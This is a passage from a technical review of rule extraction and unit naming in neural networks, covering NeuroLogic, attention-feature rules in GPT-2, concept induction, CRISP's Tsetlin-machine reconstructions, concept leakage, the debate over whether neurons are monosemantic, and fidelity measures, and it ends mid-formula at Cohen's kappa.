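Another way to avoid chaining is to write rules for a single layer. *From Neural Representations to Interpretable Logic Rules* (Geng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents NeuroLogic, which turns some units of a chosen layer into predicates and writes rules that lead from those predicates directly to the class, skipping the layers above. The layers below stay neural unless a separate grounding step interprets the predicates. Because the method needs no substitution, it can run on networks far too large for DeepRED. The researchers applied it to ResNet-50 and to a transformer that recognises emotions in tweets.

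### Purity

NeuroLogic sets a separate threshold for each combination of unit and class. For a class c, it scores a threshold t by its purity:

Purity(t) = (share of inputs in c with activation ≥ t) + (share of all other inputs with activation < t)

Suppose a unit's activations are 0.2, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.4 on four sad tweets, and 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0 on five other tweets. The method tries evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and the unit's mean activation on the class, which is 0.9 for the sad tweets.

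| Threshold | Sad tweets at or above it | Other tweets below it | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 1.15 |
| 0.6 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 1.55 |
| 0.9 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 1.55 |

A unit that separates the class perfectly scores 2, and an uninformative unit scores 1 at any threshold. For example, if 30% of tweets exceed the threshold regardless of emotion, the sum is 0.3 + 0.7. A unit that responds to every class except c also scores at most about 1, although "this unit is off" would be a good condition for c.

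Purity gives the class and everything else equal weight, however rare the class is. For example, a unit that is on for 95% of the images in its class and off for 95% of the others has a purity of 1.9. With 1,000 equally common classes, 100 out of 100,000 images belong to the class, and the unit is on for 95 of them. It is also on for 4,995 other images, so about 98% of the images that satisfy the predicate belong to other classes. Rules for tasks with many classes therefore need several predicates, even when each has a high purity.

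For the transformer, the method keeps the units with the highest purity for each class. Geng and colleagues instead chose units by contribution in their experiments on flowers, digits and photographs, and used purity only to set the thresholds. A unit's contribution is its activation times its weight in the next layer, averaged over the inputs of the class. Purity depends on activations alone, so a unit can have a purity of 2 even if its weight in the output layer is 0. A rule with that unit would predict the class very well even though the unit doesn't affect the network's output.

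### From observed patterns to a shorter rule

The next step feeds every training input of a class through the network and records which predicates are true. Each distinct pattern becomes one clause of a DNF rule. In the paper's example, five inputs produce three different patterns of four predicates, which give the rule

(P1 and P2 and P3 and P4) or (P1 and P2 and P3 and not P4) or (P1 and P2 and not P3 and P4)

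This is the same as "P1 and P2, and at least one of P3 and P4". NeuroLogic uses a decision tree to find such shorter forms, because a tree can leave out conditions that don't affect the class.

Before any shortening or pruning, the DNF rule covers every training input of its class by construction. Its quality depends on how many inputs from other classes show the same patterns, and on whether new inputs show patterns that were absent from the training data. The method groups inputs by their labels, not by the network's predictions, so in effect it trains a rule-based classifier on the labels, with the network's units as features. The rules can match the network's outputs closely, but nothing in the procedure favors rules that reproduce the network's mistakes.

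### Flowers, digits and photographs

The smallest test used a network with two hidden layers of 12 units that sorts irises into three species by petal and sepal size. Two species had units of their own. *Versicolor* had none, and its rule is that five predicates belonging to the other two species are all false. The rules made the same kinds of errors as the network, in the same numbers. The predicates came from the first hidden layer, where each is a threshold on a weighted sum of the four measurements, so the researchers could translate them into boxes such as "petal length below a certain value". The translated rules classified 95.8% of flowers correctly, compared with 96.7% for a decision tree.

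For MNIST digits, the researchers used a network with 256 units per layer and again took the predicates from the first hidden layer. The rules classified 89.4% of test images correctly, compared with 97.6% for the network. An image counted as classified only if it matched the rules for exactly one digit, which is stricter than picking the digit with the highest score. The rules' accuracy using only the first hidden layer fits the earlier finding that even probes on an untrained network do well on MNIST.

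The rules are far too long to read. Even with rare patterns removed, each digit still had about 1,637 clauses over about 18 predicates. The total is more than 16,000 clauses for 60,000 training images, or fewer than four images per clause, which makes the rules closer to a lookup table than to an explanation.

The individual predicates are more informative. Each one depends on a weighted sum of pixels, and when Geng and colleagues displayed the weights as pictures, many looked like templates of digits. One predicate for the digit 1 gave more weight to left-leaning strokes, and another gave more weight to right-leaning strokes. When the researchers replaced each predicate with a count of the bright pixels an image shares with the template, accuracy fell to 83.4%.

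In ResNet-50, the predicates came from the last hidden layer, with 15 for each of the 1,000 classes. The rules were right on 71.3% of images and the network on 76.1%. Each class had 236 clauses on average, or about 236,000 in total.

Each unit is the average of a 7 by 7 map. To link the predicates to parts of the image, Geng and colleagues enlarged this map to the size of the image, covered the area where its values were highest, and ran the network again. If the predicate changed from true to false, they counted the area as relevant. A person then looked at the relevant areas of many images and named what they had in common. This produced rules such as "nose and ears and legs, so English springer", which holds for all 892 springer images, and "tires and truck body and truck head, so garbage truck", which holds for 779 of 904 garbage truck images.

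Those counts measure how many images of a class satisfy its rule, but not how many images of other classes do. Most photographs of other dogs also show a nose, ears and legs. If the rule rejects them, its predicates must respond to something more specific than their names suggest, and the readable version omits whatever distinguishes a springer from a spaniel. The names are also uncertain, since the paper describes predicate 1196 in one place as responding to the surroundings of a garbage truck, such as the road and nearby buildings, and in another as responding to the body of the truck.

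Geng and colleagues also compared NeuroLogic with ECLAIRE, CGXPlain and C5.0, a decision-tree learner, on four small data sets. They measured fidelity, number of clauses and running time. NeuroLogic used only the last hidden layer in these tests, whereas the other three methods' final rules have conditions on the input. Any advantage NeuroLogic has in size or speed therefore comes partly from not explaining how the network computes that layer from the input. A fair comparison would either ground NeuroLogic's predicates in the input and count the extra conditions, or let C5.0 learn from the last hidden layer too.

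### Emotions in tweets, layer by layer

In the transformer experiment, Geng and colleagues applied the same procedure to every layer of DistilBERT in turn. DistilBERT is a smaller version of the language model BERT and has six transformer layers. They used a copy further trained on the emotion task from *TweetEval* (2020), which has 3,257 training tweets and 1,421 test tweets, each labelled with anger, joy, sadness or optimism.

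Rules from layer 1 were right on 38.92% of the test tweets, no better than always answering "anger", which is the correct label for 558 of them (39.3%). Rules from layer 6 were right on 80.58%, compared with 80.59% for the network.

To find out what a predicate depends on, the researchers masked the words of a tweet and checked which ones changed the predicate from true to false when masked. For the predicates of the sadness class, these words were mostly function words in the early layers. Function words have a grammatical role but little meaning of their own. In the last layer, the predicates depended on words that express sadness.

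The match at layer 6 is probably even closer than the percentages suggest. philschmid's public description of the model, *DistilBERT-tweet-eval-emotion*, lists its accuracy as both 80.59% and 80.577%. No whole number of correct tweets out of 1,421 gives 80.59%, but 1,145 gives 80.577%, which rounds to the same 80.58% as the rules.

But these figures measure accuracy on the labels, not fidelity. If the rules and the network each get 1,145 tweets right, they could both be right on as few as 869, with each right on 276 tweets that the other gets wrong. Fidelity could therefore be anywhere from 61% to 100%. It is likely to be near the top of this range, since both use the same final representations, but measuring it requires counting how often their answers match.

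The change in the words is also weaker evidence than it looks. Predicates that can't separate sad tweets from others reveal little about how the network detects sadness, so the function words may appear at layer 1 only because no better units were available. The result supports the claim that some units in layer 6 respond to sad words, but it doesn't show that the network processes grammar first and then turns it into emotion.

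### Would a linear probe show the same rise?

Rule accuracy could rise with depth because information about emotion becomes available only in later layers, or because information that is spread over many units in early layers becomes concentrated in a few units later. A linear probe can help distinguish these cases because it uses all the units of a layer at once.

Experiments on related models suggest that a probe's accuracy would also rise, but from a higher starting point. In *FinBERT* (2019), a classifier for the sentiment of financial texts reached 76% accuracy on the first of BERT's 12 layers and 86% on the last, though it isn't a pure probe because the layers underneath were trained along with it. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) compares probes for ten emotions with a classifier that uses only weighted word counts. The word-count classifier scored 54.6%, and the probe on the best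 layer scored 63.6%. A probe should therefore score well above 38.92% on four emotions even if its layer only preserved which words occur.

The rise may also end earlier for a probe. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (2025) reports probe accuracies of about 14% at the start of two language models and over 60% and 70% a quarter of the way up. Accuracy peaks halfway through one model and three quarters of the way through the other. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) finds no significant gain after layer 10. These models were trained to predict the next word, so keeping emotions distinct in the last layers is less useful than it is in a network trained to name emotions. Small models can also need most of their layers. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) finds that probes on the six-layer distilgpt2 do best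 around layers 5 and 6, although on different tasks.

*Context-Gated Associative Retrieval* (2026) comes closest to explaining the difference. On three text classification data sets, linear probes did best in the early to middle layers, but the representations aligned with the output vectors for the right answers only in the final layers. Rules may lag behind probes in a similar way, since they depend on how well the classes align with individual units. In *From Encoding to Generation*, a probe pushed to use few units reached 60.9%, compared with 63.6% for one that used them all, so emotion was spread over many partly redundant units.

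The test would be easy to run with the procedure from *DeeBERT* (2020), which lets a model stop early on easy inputs. It trains the whole network with a classifier on its last layer, freezes the network, then trains a separate classifier on each lower layer. If such probes on DistilBERT scored, say, 65% at layer 1, most of the rise from 38.92% to 80.58% would come from single units indicating the class better, and only the rest from new information. Whatever the probes scored, they would not show how the layers cause the change.

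### Rules for attention features

Instead of predicting the model's answer from one layer, rules can describe how a single component turns its input into its output. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, did this for the attention heads of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. An attention head is a part of an attention layer that collects information from earlier words. For a word at position t, it computes

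yₜ = Σᵢ aₜᵢ W_V xᵢ

where xᵢ is the vector at position i, W_V is a learned matrix, and aₜᵢ is the share of attention that position t gives to position i. The shares add up to 1.

Individual units of these vectors are hard to interpret, so Friedman and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rewrite each vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list. Each direction is a feature, and it is active when its weight is above zero. The rules use features of the head's input as conditions to predict when a feature of its output is active.

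Two numbers calculated from the head's weights determine the form of a rule. The value score of an input feature k measures how much k raises the output feature when the head attends to k. The attention score of a pair (q, k) measures how strongly a word with feature q attends to an earlier word with feature k.

- A skip-gram rule arises when both scores are high. One output feature in the first layer is active at "then" if "If" occurred earlier, with any words in between.
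- An absence rule arises when another feature attracts more attention than k but has a negative value score. One feature is active at "com" after "://", as at the end of a web address, unless "twitter" occurs in the text.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature becomes more active when the word "games" appears several times.

A small example shows how a rule about the absence of a distracting word can become a rule about how often it occurs. Suppose the promoting word has an attention score of 2 and a value score of 1, and a distracting word has an attention score of 3 and a value score of −0.1. Each word's share of attention is proportional to the exponential of its attention score, which is about 7.4 for the promoting word and 20.1 for a distractor. Without a distractor, the promoting word gets all the attention and the output is 1. With one distractor, it gets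 27% and the output falls to 0.27 − 0.07 = 0.20. Two distractors reduce the output to 0.07 and three to 0.02. With four, the output is negative and the feature is off. The exact rule is "the promoting word occurs and there are at most three distractors", although either a skip-gram or an absence rule would describe many texts correctly.

### How well the attention rules fit

There are 24,576 input features, so each output feature has about 600 million possible pairs of conditions. Friedman and colleagues kept the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 features that attend to it most strongly. They ranked these 10,000 pairs either by their scores or by how much each pair affected the output feature on a small set of texts. The final description is an OR of the top pairs, so it is in disjunctive normal form with two conditions per clause.

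They then sampled 100 output features from each head and tested whether the rules predict when a feature is active. Precision is the share of predicted activations that are real, and recall is the share of real activations that the rules predict. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Half of the test texts for each feature were positive examples, which had the feature's highest activations, and half were negative examples, which were random texts in which it was off. This makes the test fairly easy. A rule that always fires has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, which gives an F1 of 67%. Friedman and colleagues point out that random texts seldom resemble the positive examples, so a rule that is too broad loses little precision. The test also excludes weak activations.

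By this measure, about 100 skip-gram rules describe most of the features well. Features in the early layers fit best, and some need only one pair, such as "If" and "then". A feature for texts about vehicles needs more pairs, such as "vehicle" followed by "cruise" or "truck" followed by "seat", but is still easy to understand because the pairs don't interact. Features in higher layers need more pairs and still fit less well. Friedman and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because the autoencoder didn't divide the vectors into input features that suit rules.

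Features are hard to describe with skip-gram rules when inputs compete for attention. Distractors exist for more than a quarter of first-layer features according to the paper's abstract, and for more than a third according to its introduction. They are more common in higher layers. Only 5% to 25% of the texts that match a skip-gram pattern also contain the distractor, so a rule that ignores it can still score well. To test whether distractors matter, the researchers took texts that activated a first-layer feature and added one to four copies of a distracting word at the beginning. The average activation fell as they added more copies.

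This is better evidence about the computation than a match on existing texts. The researchers derived the distractor from the head's weights, predicted its effect, and then changed the input to test the prediction. People who look only at the texts that activate a feature most strongly would probably miss such a rule, because those texts don't contain the distractor.

### One component or the last layer

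NeuroLogic's rules for layer 1 of DistilBERT predict the final class from the layer's output, without modelling the layers in between. The attention rules for the first layer of GPT-2 predict part of that layer's output from its input. NeuroLogic's accuracy is low at the first layer because most of the computation happens in later layers, while the attention rules fit best there because their conditions are close to actual words.

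That closeness makes the attention rules easier to check. Anyone can search a text for "If" and "then", but evaluating a condition on a unit in the last hidden layer requires the whole network. A rule derived from a head's weights can also predict the effect of a change that no existing text contains. However, it doesn't explain why the model produced a particular output, which is what most users want to know. Friedman and colleagues don't describe what the output features mean, and a feature may have little effect on the next word. Rules for the last layer do predict the answer, on four out of five tweets in DistilBERT's case.

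Describing more components would narrow this gap but require many more rules. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and the researchers' autoencoders have 2,048 features per head. At 100 rules per feature, the attention heads alone would need about 29 million rules. These would still omit the feed-forward layers, which lie between the attention layers and process each word's vector separately. Above the first layer, the rules' conditions are themselves features that need rules. Friedman and colleagues expect that substituting those rules for the conditions would produce a growing list of increasingly complex rules, the same problem that made DeepRED's merged rule sets unreadable.

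## Finding out what the last hidden units respond to

A reader learns nothing about images from a rule such as "class 2 if unit 54 and not unit 3", however well it matches the network. Padalkar and colleagues give an example of grounding such a rule. Once someone names the two kernels, it becomes "bathroom if bathtub and not bed". The named rule is an explanation only if kernel 54 responds to bathtubs and kernel 3 to beds.

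### Naming a kernel from its strongest images

The simplest method is to look at the images that activate a kernel most, as Townsend and colleagues did for "crowd" and "grass". Ngan, Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues (2024) applied the same rule extractor to medical X-rays in *From explanation to intervention*, and described naming kernels by eye as difficult. Automatic methods need a list of possible names, but in radiology perhaps nobody knows in advance which concepts to include. So Ngan and colleagues showed the kernels to clinicians and removed those without a clinical meaning, which didn't reduce the model's performance.

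Padalkar and colleagues automated the naming with ADE20K, a collection of photographs in which people have marked the object that each pixel belongs to. For each kernel in the rules, the procedure works as follows:

1. It finds the ten marked photographs on which the kernel's map has the highest norm.
2. It enlarges each map to the size of the photograph and uses it as a mask, so that only the area where the kernel responds remains.
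3. It scores each object c by its share of that area: score(c) = pixels of c in the area ÷ all pixels in the area.
4. It adds up each object's scores over the ten photographs and normalises the totals.
5. It names the kernel after the top object and any others whose scores are within a chosen margin of the top score.

In the paper's example, kernel 12 scores 0.5 for cabinets, 0.4 for door and 0.1 for drawer. With a margin of 0.1, its name is "cabinets1_door1". If another kernel is already called "cabinets1", the name becomes "cabinets2_door1". A margin of 0.05 would leave only "cabinets".

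The paper calls this score IoU (intersection over union), but a true IoU divides by the area that the object and the mask cover together. The difference can change which object a kernel is named after. Suppose a kernel responds to an area of 100 pixels, of which 60 belong to a wall and 40 to a light switch. The whole wall covers 5,000 pixels and the whole switch covers 40. The paper's formula gives the wall 0.6 and the switch 0.4, so the kernel is named after the wall. True IoU gives the wall 60/5,040, or about 0.01, and the switch 40/100, or 0.4. An older method, Network Dissection, uses true IoU. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* explains that this method compares the areas of a kernel's strongest activations with the output of a separate segmentation model.

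The paper's formula therefore favours large objects. This may explain two of the room rules quoted earlier, "bathroom if wall1" and "bathroom if wall2". Bedrooms and kitchens have walls too, so these kernels presumably respond to something more specific, such as tiles.

To check the names, Padalkar and colleagues took test images that the rules had classified correctly and looked at the kernels that were on in the rule that fired. They counted a success when they could see at least one object from a kernel's name in the area where the kernel responded. The share of successes rose as they widened the margin from 0.05 to 0.2, which is unsurprising because a wider margin puts more objects in each name. Kernels trained with Elite BackProp had a higher share of successes overall, which is more informative because their names contained fewer objects.

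The check leaves out the images that the rules misclassified, where a misleading name would do the most harm. It also leaves out kernels that are off, so it can't show whether a bed reliably turns on the "bed" kernel, which is what someone reading "not bed" in a rule needs to know.

Each unit's name comes from the ten images that activate it most strongly, but the rules use a much lower activation threshold. A name that fits those ten images may not fit the thousands of images just above the threshold.

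### Searching for a name and testing it on new images

Concept induction replaces the fixed list of objects with a large body of background knowledge and adds a test on new images. In *Towards a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues applied it to a layer of 64 units near the output of a network that classifies ten kinds of scene.

For each unit, the positive examples are images that activate it to at least 80% of its maximum, and the negative examples are those that reach at most 20%. A search program then looks for a description that fits the positive examples and not the negative ones. It chooses from about two million classes derived from Wikipedia's categories, and it can combine two classes with "and". Human annotations list the objects in each image for the search program, but the network never receives them. The score of a description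 E is its coverage:

coverage(E) = (positive examples that fit E + negative examples that don't) ÷ all examples

The best name for unit 1 was "cross_walk". To test it, the researchers searched Google Images for that name and ran 186 of the photographs through the network. Unit 1 activated on 165 of them (88.7%), which confirmed the name because the researchers require at least 80%. It also activated on 28.9% of the photographs they had found by searching for the other units' names.

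Fourteen of the 64 units never activated. Of the remaining 50 names, 20 passed the test. The table shows five of the 50.

| Unit | Name | Coverage | Activates on images of the name | Activates on other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cross_walk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 41 | open_fireplace, coffee_table | 0.992 | 88.5% | 16.4% |
| 43 | central_reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| 28 | flooring, fluorescent_tube | 1.000 | 38.3% | 33.2% |
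| 60 | paper_towels, jar | 0.999 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

All 50 names had a coverage of at least 0.96, so coverage didn't help identify which names would fail. This may be because coverage can be high when positive examples are rare. With 5 positive and 1,200 negative examples, a description that fits no image has a coverage of 1,200/1,205, or 0.996. Without the search for new photographs, "paper_towels, jar" would have looked like one of the best names.

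The 80% criterion uses only images of the named concept. Unit 43 meets it as a detector of central reservations, the strips between the two sides of a road, although it also activates on 85% of the other images. Of the 20 confirmed units, 13 activate on more than half of the other images. These figures somewhat overstate the problem, because the other images can also contain the named concept. For example, a photograph found by searching for "road" may well contain a crosswalk.

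Suppose that one image in 20 shows a crosswalk and that unit 1 behaves as it did in the test. When the unit is on, the probability of a crosswalk is

0.05 × 0.887 ÷ (0.05 × 0.887 + 0.95 × 0.289) ≈ 14%

When the unit is off, the probability of a crosswalk is under 1%. A reader can therefore trust "not crosswalk" in a rule much more than "crosswalk", even though the unit's name is confirmed. Dalal and colleagues recognise this problem and attach an error margin to each name, which estimates how likely an activating image is to show the concept. Including these margins would make a rule less elegant, but it would show readers how uncertain each name is.

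A unit's name also depends on who or what proposes it. The researchers repeated the test with names from the language model GPT-4 and from CLIP-Dissect, which matches units to common English words using a model trained on images and text. Concept induction produced 19 different confirmed names, GPT-4 14 and CLIP-Dissect 5. Yet people found GPT-4's concepts easier to understand than those from concept induction, and preferred human explanations to both.

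### Rebuilding the last hidden layer from pixels

A unit can be described by explicit conditions on the input instead of by a name. *CRISP* (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) learned such conditions for every unit in the last hidden layer of a binary network, whose weights are all 1 or −1.

They used two kinds of network, both with six convolutional blocks, four fully connected blocks and an output layer. The last hidden layer has 256 units, and a unit counts as on when its activation is above zero. The first kind has binary weights only. The second also has binary hidden activations, and its output layer uses only the signs of the 256 activations. Thresholding at zero therefore discards nothing that the second network's output layer uses.

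The conditions come from Tsetlin Machines. A Tsetlin Machine learns a set of clauses, each of which is an AND of true-or-false statements and their negations. Some clauses vote for "on" and others for "off", and the votes decide the prediction. Chan and colleagues first train the network, freeze it and record which of the 256 units are on for each image. For each unit, they then train a machine with 50 clauses to predict the unit's state from the pixels, without using the layers in between.

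The machines take only true-or-false inputs, so the researchers convert each pixel's brightness into eight statements. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into eight levels, numbered 0 to 7, and the statements run from "above level 0" to "above level 7", which is never true. A pixel with brightness 0.4 is at level 3, so its first three statements are true. A clause might require one pixel to be above level 2 and another not to be above level 0.

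Fidelity here is the share of test images on which a machine predicts its unit's state correctly, averaged over all 256 units. Besides MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR10, the researchers used KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and SVHN (photographed house numbers).

| Images | Binary weights: network accuracy | Binary weights: fidelity per unit | Fully binary: network accuracy | Fully binary: fidelity per unit |
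|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.7% | 86.0% | 99.0% | 84.3% |
| KMNIST | 98.9% | 74.6% | 96.9% | 73.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 94.2% | 83.9% | 87.8% | 85.1% |
| SVHN | 95.0% | 67.8% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR10 | 91.1% | 71.5% | 65.4% | 71.0% |

Always guessing a unit's more common state would be right 65% of the time on average, ranging from 61% to 74% across data sets. Compared with guessing at 65% accuracy, the machines cut errors by more than half on MNIST but by only about a sixth on CIFAR10. Chan and colleagues say that fidelity for the fully binary SVHN network is close to what guessing achieves.

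Clauses about pixels thus work tolerably for centred digits and clothes but poorly for colour photographs. A more accurate network isn't necessarily easier to rebuild. The SVHN network with binary weights classifies 95% of images correctly, but its units have the lowest fidelity in the table.

#### The injection test

To test whether the reconstructed layer is good enough to classify images, which fidelity per unit doesn't show, Chan and colleagues fed the predicted on/off values into the network's own output layer. They did this for the fully binary network on three of the five data sets and left the other two, SVHN and CIFAR10, where that network is less accurate, for later work.

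| Images | Original activations | Activations reduced to on/off | States predicted by the clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.98% | 98.98% | 84.68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 87.83% | 87.83% | 78.41% |
| KMNIST | 96.93% | 96.93% | 58.80% |

The first two columns are identical because this output layer takes only signs as input, so all of the lost accuracy comes from the clauses. On KMNIST, the clauses predict about 74% of the units' states correctly. They get an average of 67 of the 256 units wrong per image, and accuracy drops by 38 points.

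On MNIST, about 40 states per image are wrong, yet the output layer still gives the right digit for 85% of images. It tolerates these errors because it sums contributions from all 256 units. With inputs and weights of 1 or −1, one wrong state changes the difference between two class scores by 4 if the classes have different weights for that unit, and by nothing if the weights are the same. Before any rescaling, a class that leads another by 60 loses its lead only after 15 such changes that all favour the other class.

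Using the network's own output layer is a strength of the test, because a newly trained classifier could learn to compensate for the clauses' errors. But the test measures accuracy on the labels, not agreement with the network. On MNIST, the two accuracies mean that agreement must be between 83.7% and 85.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, where the network makes more mistakes, agreement could be between 66.2% and 90.6%.

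The clauses may also predict a unit for the wrong reason. If training has grouped the images by class in the last hidden layer, a unit may be on for nearly every 3, 5 and 8 and off for most other digits. Clauses that roughly recognise those three digits would then predict the unit well, even if they relied on different strokes from the network. Measuring fidelity separately within each class would help detect this, since recognising a 3 doesn't help predict which 3s turn the unit on.

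#### What limits the reconstruction

In a second experiment, on SVHN and CIFAR10, Chan and colleagues varied the number of statements per pixel and found that a single statement worked best. With the median brightness as the threshold, fidelity was 87.5% on SVHN and 92.1% on CIFAR10.

The encoding probably doesn't fully explain why these figures are much higher than those in the first table. On CIFAR10, results with one, two and four statements per pixel differed by at most one point, while the two experiments differ by about 21 points. The paper doesn't name the network used for the second set of figures, and units that are nearly always on or nearly always off would be easy to predict under any encoding.

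With two equal levels of brightness, one of the two statements is never true and the other is "above half brightness", the same statement the single-statement encoding uses. The extra statement adds no information, yet fidelity on SVHN fell from 85.7% to 80.0%. Each setting had only one run, but fidelity differed by just 0.3 points between two settings with identical single-statement encodings. Some of the low fidelity must therefore come from training and not from a lack of suitable clauses. Chan and colleagues suggest that extra inputs enlarge the search while the training budget stays fixed.

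The 256 machines have 12,800 clauses in total, too many to read. The researchers therefore pool the clauses that apply to an image and draw a map of the pixels those clauses use. In the map for a handwritten 0, conditions that require dark pixels fill the background and the hole in the middle. The map shows that the clauses respond to the shape of the digit, but because it combines all 256 units, it doesn't show what unit 54 responds to.

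Chan and colleagues rightly present CRISP as a reconstruction of one representation "rather than a claim of full teacher transparency", where the teacher is the original network. The clauses connect the pixels to the last hidden layer without describing the nine blocks in between, much as ECLAIRE skips the order of the layers. When an output-layer rule uses several units, errors combine as they do in a chain of rules.

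### Training units to stand for named concepts

The designers of a concept bottleneck model name its concepts before training, so they don't have to find names for the hidden units afterwards. One part of the model computes the named concepts, and a second part predicts the class from them alone. The bird and digit classifiers of Barbiero and colleagues have this structure.

A user can correct a wrong concept value and watch the class change, which isn't possible with unnamed units. But someone has to choose the concepts and label the images, and Dalal and colleagues object that such models often depend on hand-picked lists.

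A unit can carry more information than its label names, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model has to distinguish crows from ravens, and its only concept is "black wing". Both birds have black wings, so the concept can't separate them. But if the part that predicts the concept is trained together with the part that predicts the species, the model can learn to output 0.90 for crows and 0.99 for ravens. Both values count as a correct "yes", and the second part can separate the species perfectly with a threshold of 0.95.

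A rule extractor that picks the most informative threshold, as Odense and d'Avila Garcez's does, would produce the rule "raven if black wing", where "black wing" means a value above 0.95. The rule would have perfect fidelity, but the name "black wing" would be misleading.

Rounding at 0.5 exposes this kind of leakage. Both species are rounded to 1, and if they are equally common, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The digit formulas of Barbiero and colleagues used rounded concepts and still agreed with their network on 99.6% of images, so hardly any of its answers depended on finer differences in the values. That is the easiest possible case, because the digit alone determines whether it is odd or even, so leakage can't improve accuracy. Leakage is more useful when the list of concepts is incomplete.

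Rounded values can also leak information about the class. Suppose there are 20 equally common species, and the "black wing" unit is correct for every image of 19 of them but wrongly on for every image of the last. The unit is 95% accurate, but its errors help identify that species. A unit's name can therefore be trusted only if its concept accuracy is high and its errors are unrelated to the class.

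### Does one unit have one meaning?

Every method that names single units assumes that each unit has a meaning short enough to write down. A unit that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that units can be polysemantic even without superposition, when the features lie along directions that don't match the units. Odense's experiment with principal components raised this possibility for the last hidden layer.

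Units and concepts do not match one to one in the scene classifier of Dalal and colleagues. Concept induction labeled units 22 and 54 "skyscraper" and units 23 and 31 "fire_escape", while many other units needed two concepts. CLIP-Dissect gave only 22 different words for the 64 units.

Much of the case that single units are hard to interpret comes from other networks. Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* recounts the best-known evidence before arguing against it. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model from 2023, the median unit scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Another 2023 project found about 1.7% of a language model's units interpretable by its most generous measure.

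Cammarata now thinks researchers misread this evidence. Almost no units in the last layer of InceptionV1 had been interpretable. In a version with the same size and training data, but with architectural changes that help deep layers learn, 99% to 100% of the units in that layer were easy to interpret. Units in networks with less capacity covered broader concepts, such as all cars instead of one kind of car, but didn't combine unrelated ones. If this holds generally, whether "unit 54" can have a name depends on how the network was built, and some existing classifiers will be much harder to ground than others.

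For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job. A pole is one sign of a unit's activation, so a unit with one meaning when positive and another when negative counts as two clean poles. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says they depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one thing. For example, one unit first detected "iy", then "diy" as well, and later "do it yourself". These meanings form a single family because each grew out of the one before, but someone reading a rule that uses the unit would still need all three names.

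According to the news summary *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of units matter is still an open question.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied what a unit adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. One unit in a Llama model activates both for a password-cracking tool, John the Ripper, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the unit adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a unit contributed two unrelated concepts at once about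 1% of the time or less.

This finding helps less with grounding than it may seem. It covers only what a unit contributes "at once", so a unit could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. In a classifier's last hidden layer, a unit's output weights already show which classes it favours, but not what turns it on. A unit that always raises the score for "bathroom" might turn on for taps, tiles or towels, so a rule that uses it would have one clear effect but no single input concept to name the unit by.

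*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, found that most units in a newer Qwen model have a single role or one that far outweighs the rest, though some are polysemantic. Given short descriptions of the units, a second model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a unit would activate in a passage, but the comparison passages were random text, which made the task easier. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead assumes that many units have several distinct meanings, and describing each one separately improves its predictions of activations.

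Tigges and colleagues also found that units have most of their influence at the extremes, above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd. Setting the weakest 92.2% of activations to zero for each word raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated this kind of test on 23 models with the same limit on the loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their units but more units in total, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Even if every unit had one clear meaning, a reader would have more units to follow in a larger model.

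If last hidden units in classifiers behave in the same way, a name is most reliable for a predicate that is true only at extreme activations. Rule extractors choose their thresholds for other reasons. NeSyFOLD's threshold is below the mean for many kernels, so its predicates are often true at activations where names based on the most strongly activating images have not been tested. Raising the threshold to the 97th percentile would make the names more reliable, but each predicate would then be true for only 3% of images. With ten equally common classes, a rule with a single positive condition could then cover at most 30% of its class.

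## What agreement with the network's answers shows and what it misses

A good name makes a rule readable, but a readable rule can still be wrong about the network. The usual check is fidelity. For N test inputs, it is

fidelity = (1/N) Σᵢ [R(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)]

where R(xᵢ) is the class that the rules give to input i and f(xᵢ) is the network's class. The bracket counts as 1 when the two are the same and as 0 otherwise. Because the formula contains only answers, its value depends on how often each answer occurs and on which inputs the researchers test, as well as on the rules.

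### Agreement by chance

Suppose a network screens 1,000 patients for a rare disease and flags 50 of them. A rule set that never flags anyone agrees with the network on the other 950, so its fidelity is 95%, even though it explains none of the flags. A rule set therefore has to beat the baseline of always giving the network's most common answer.

Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that corrects for chance:

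κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

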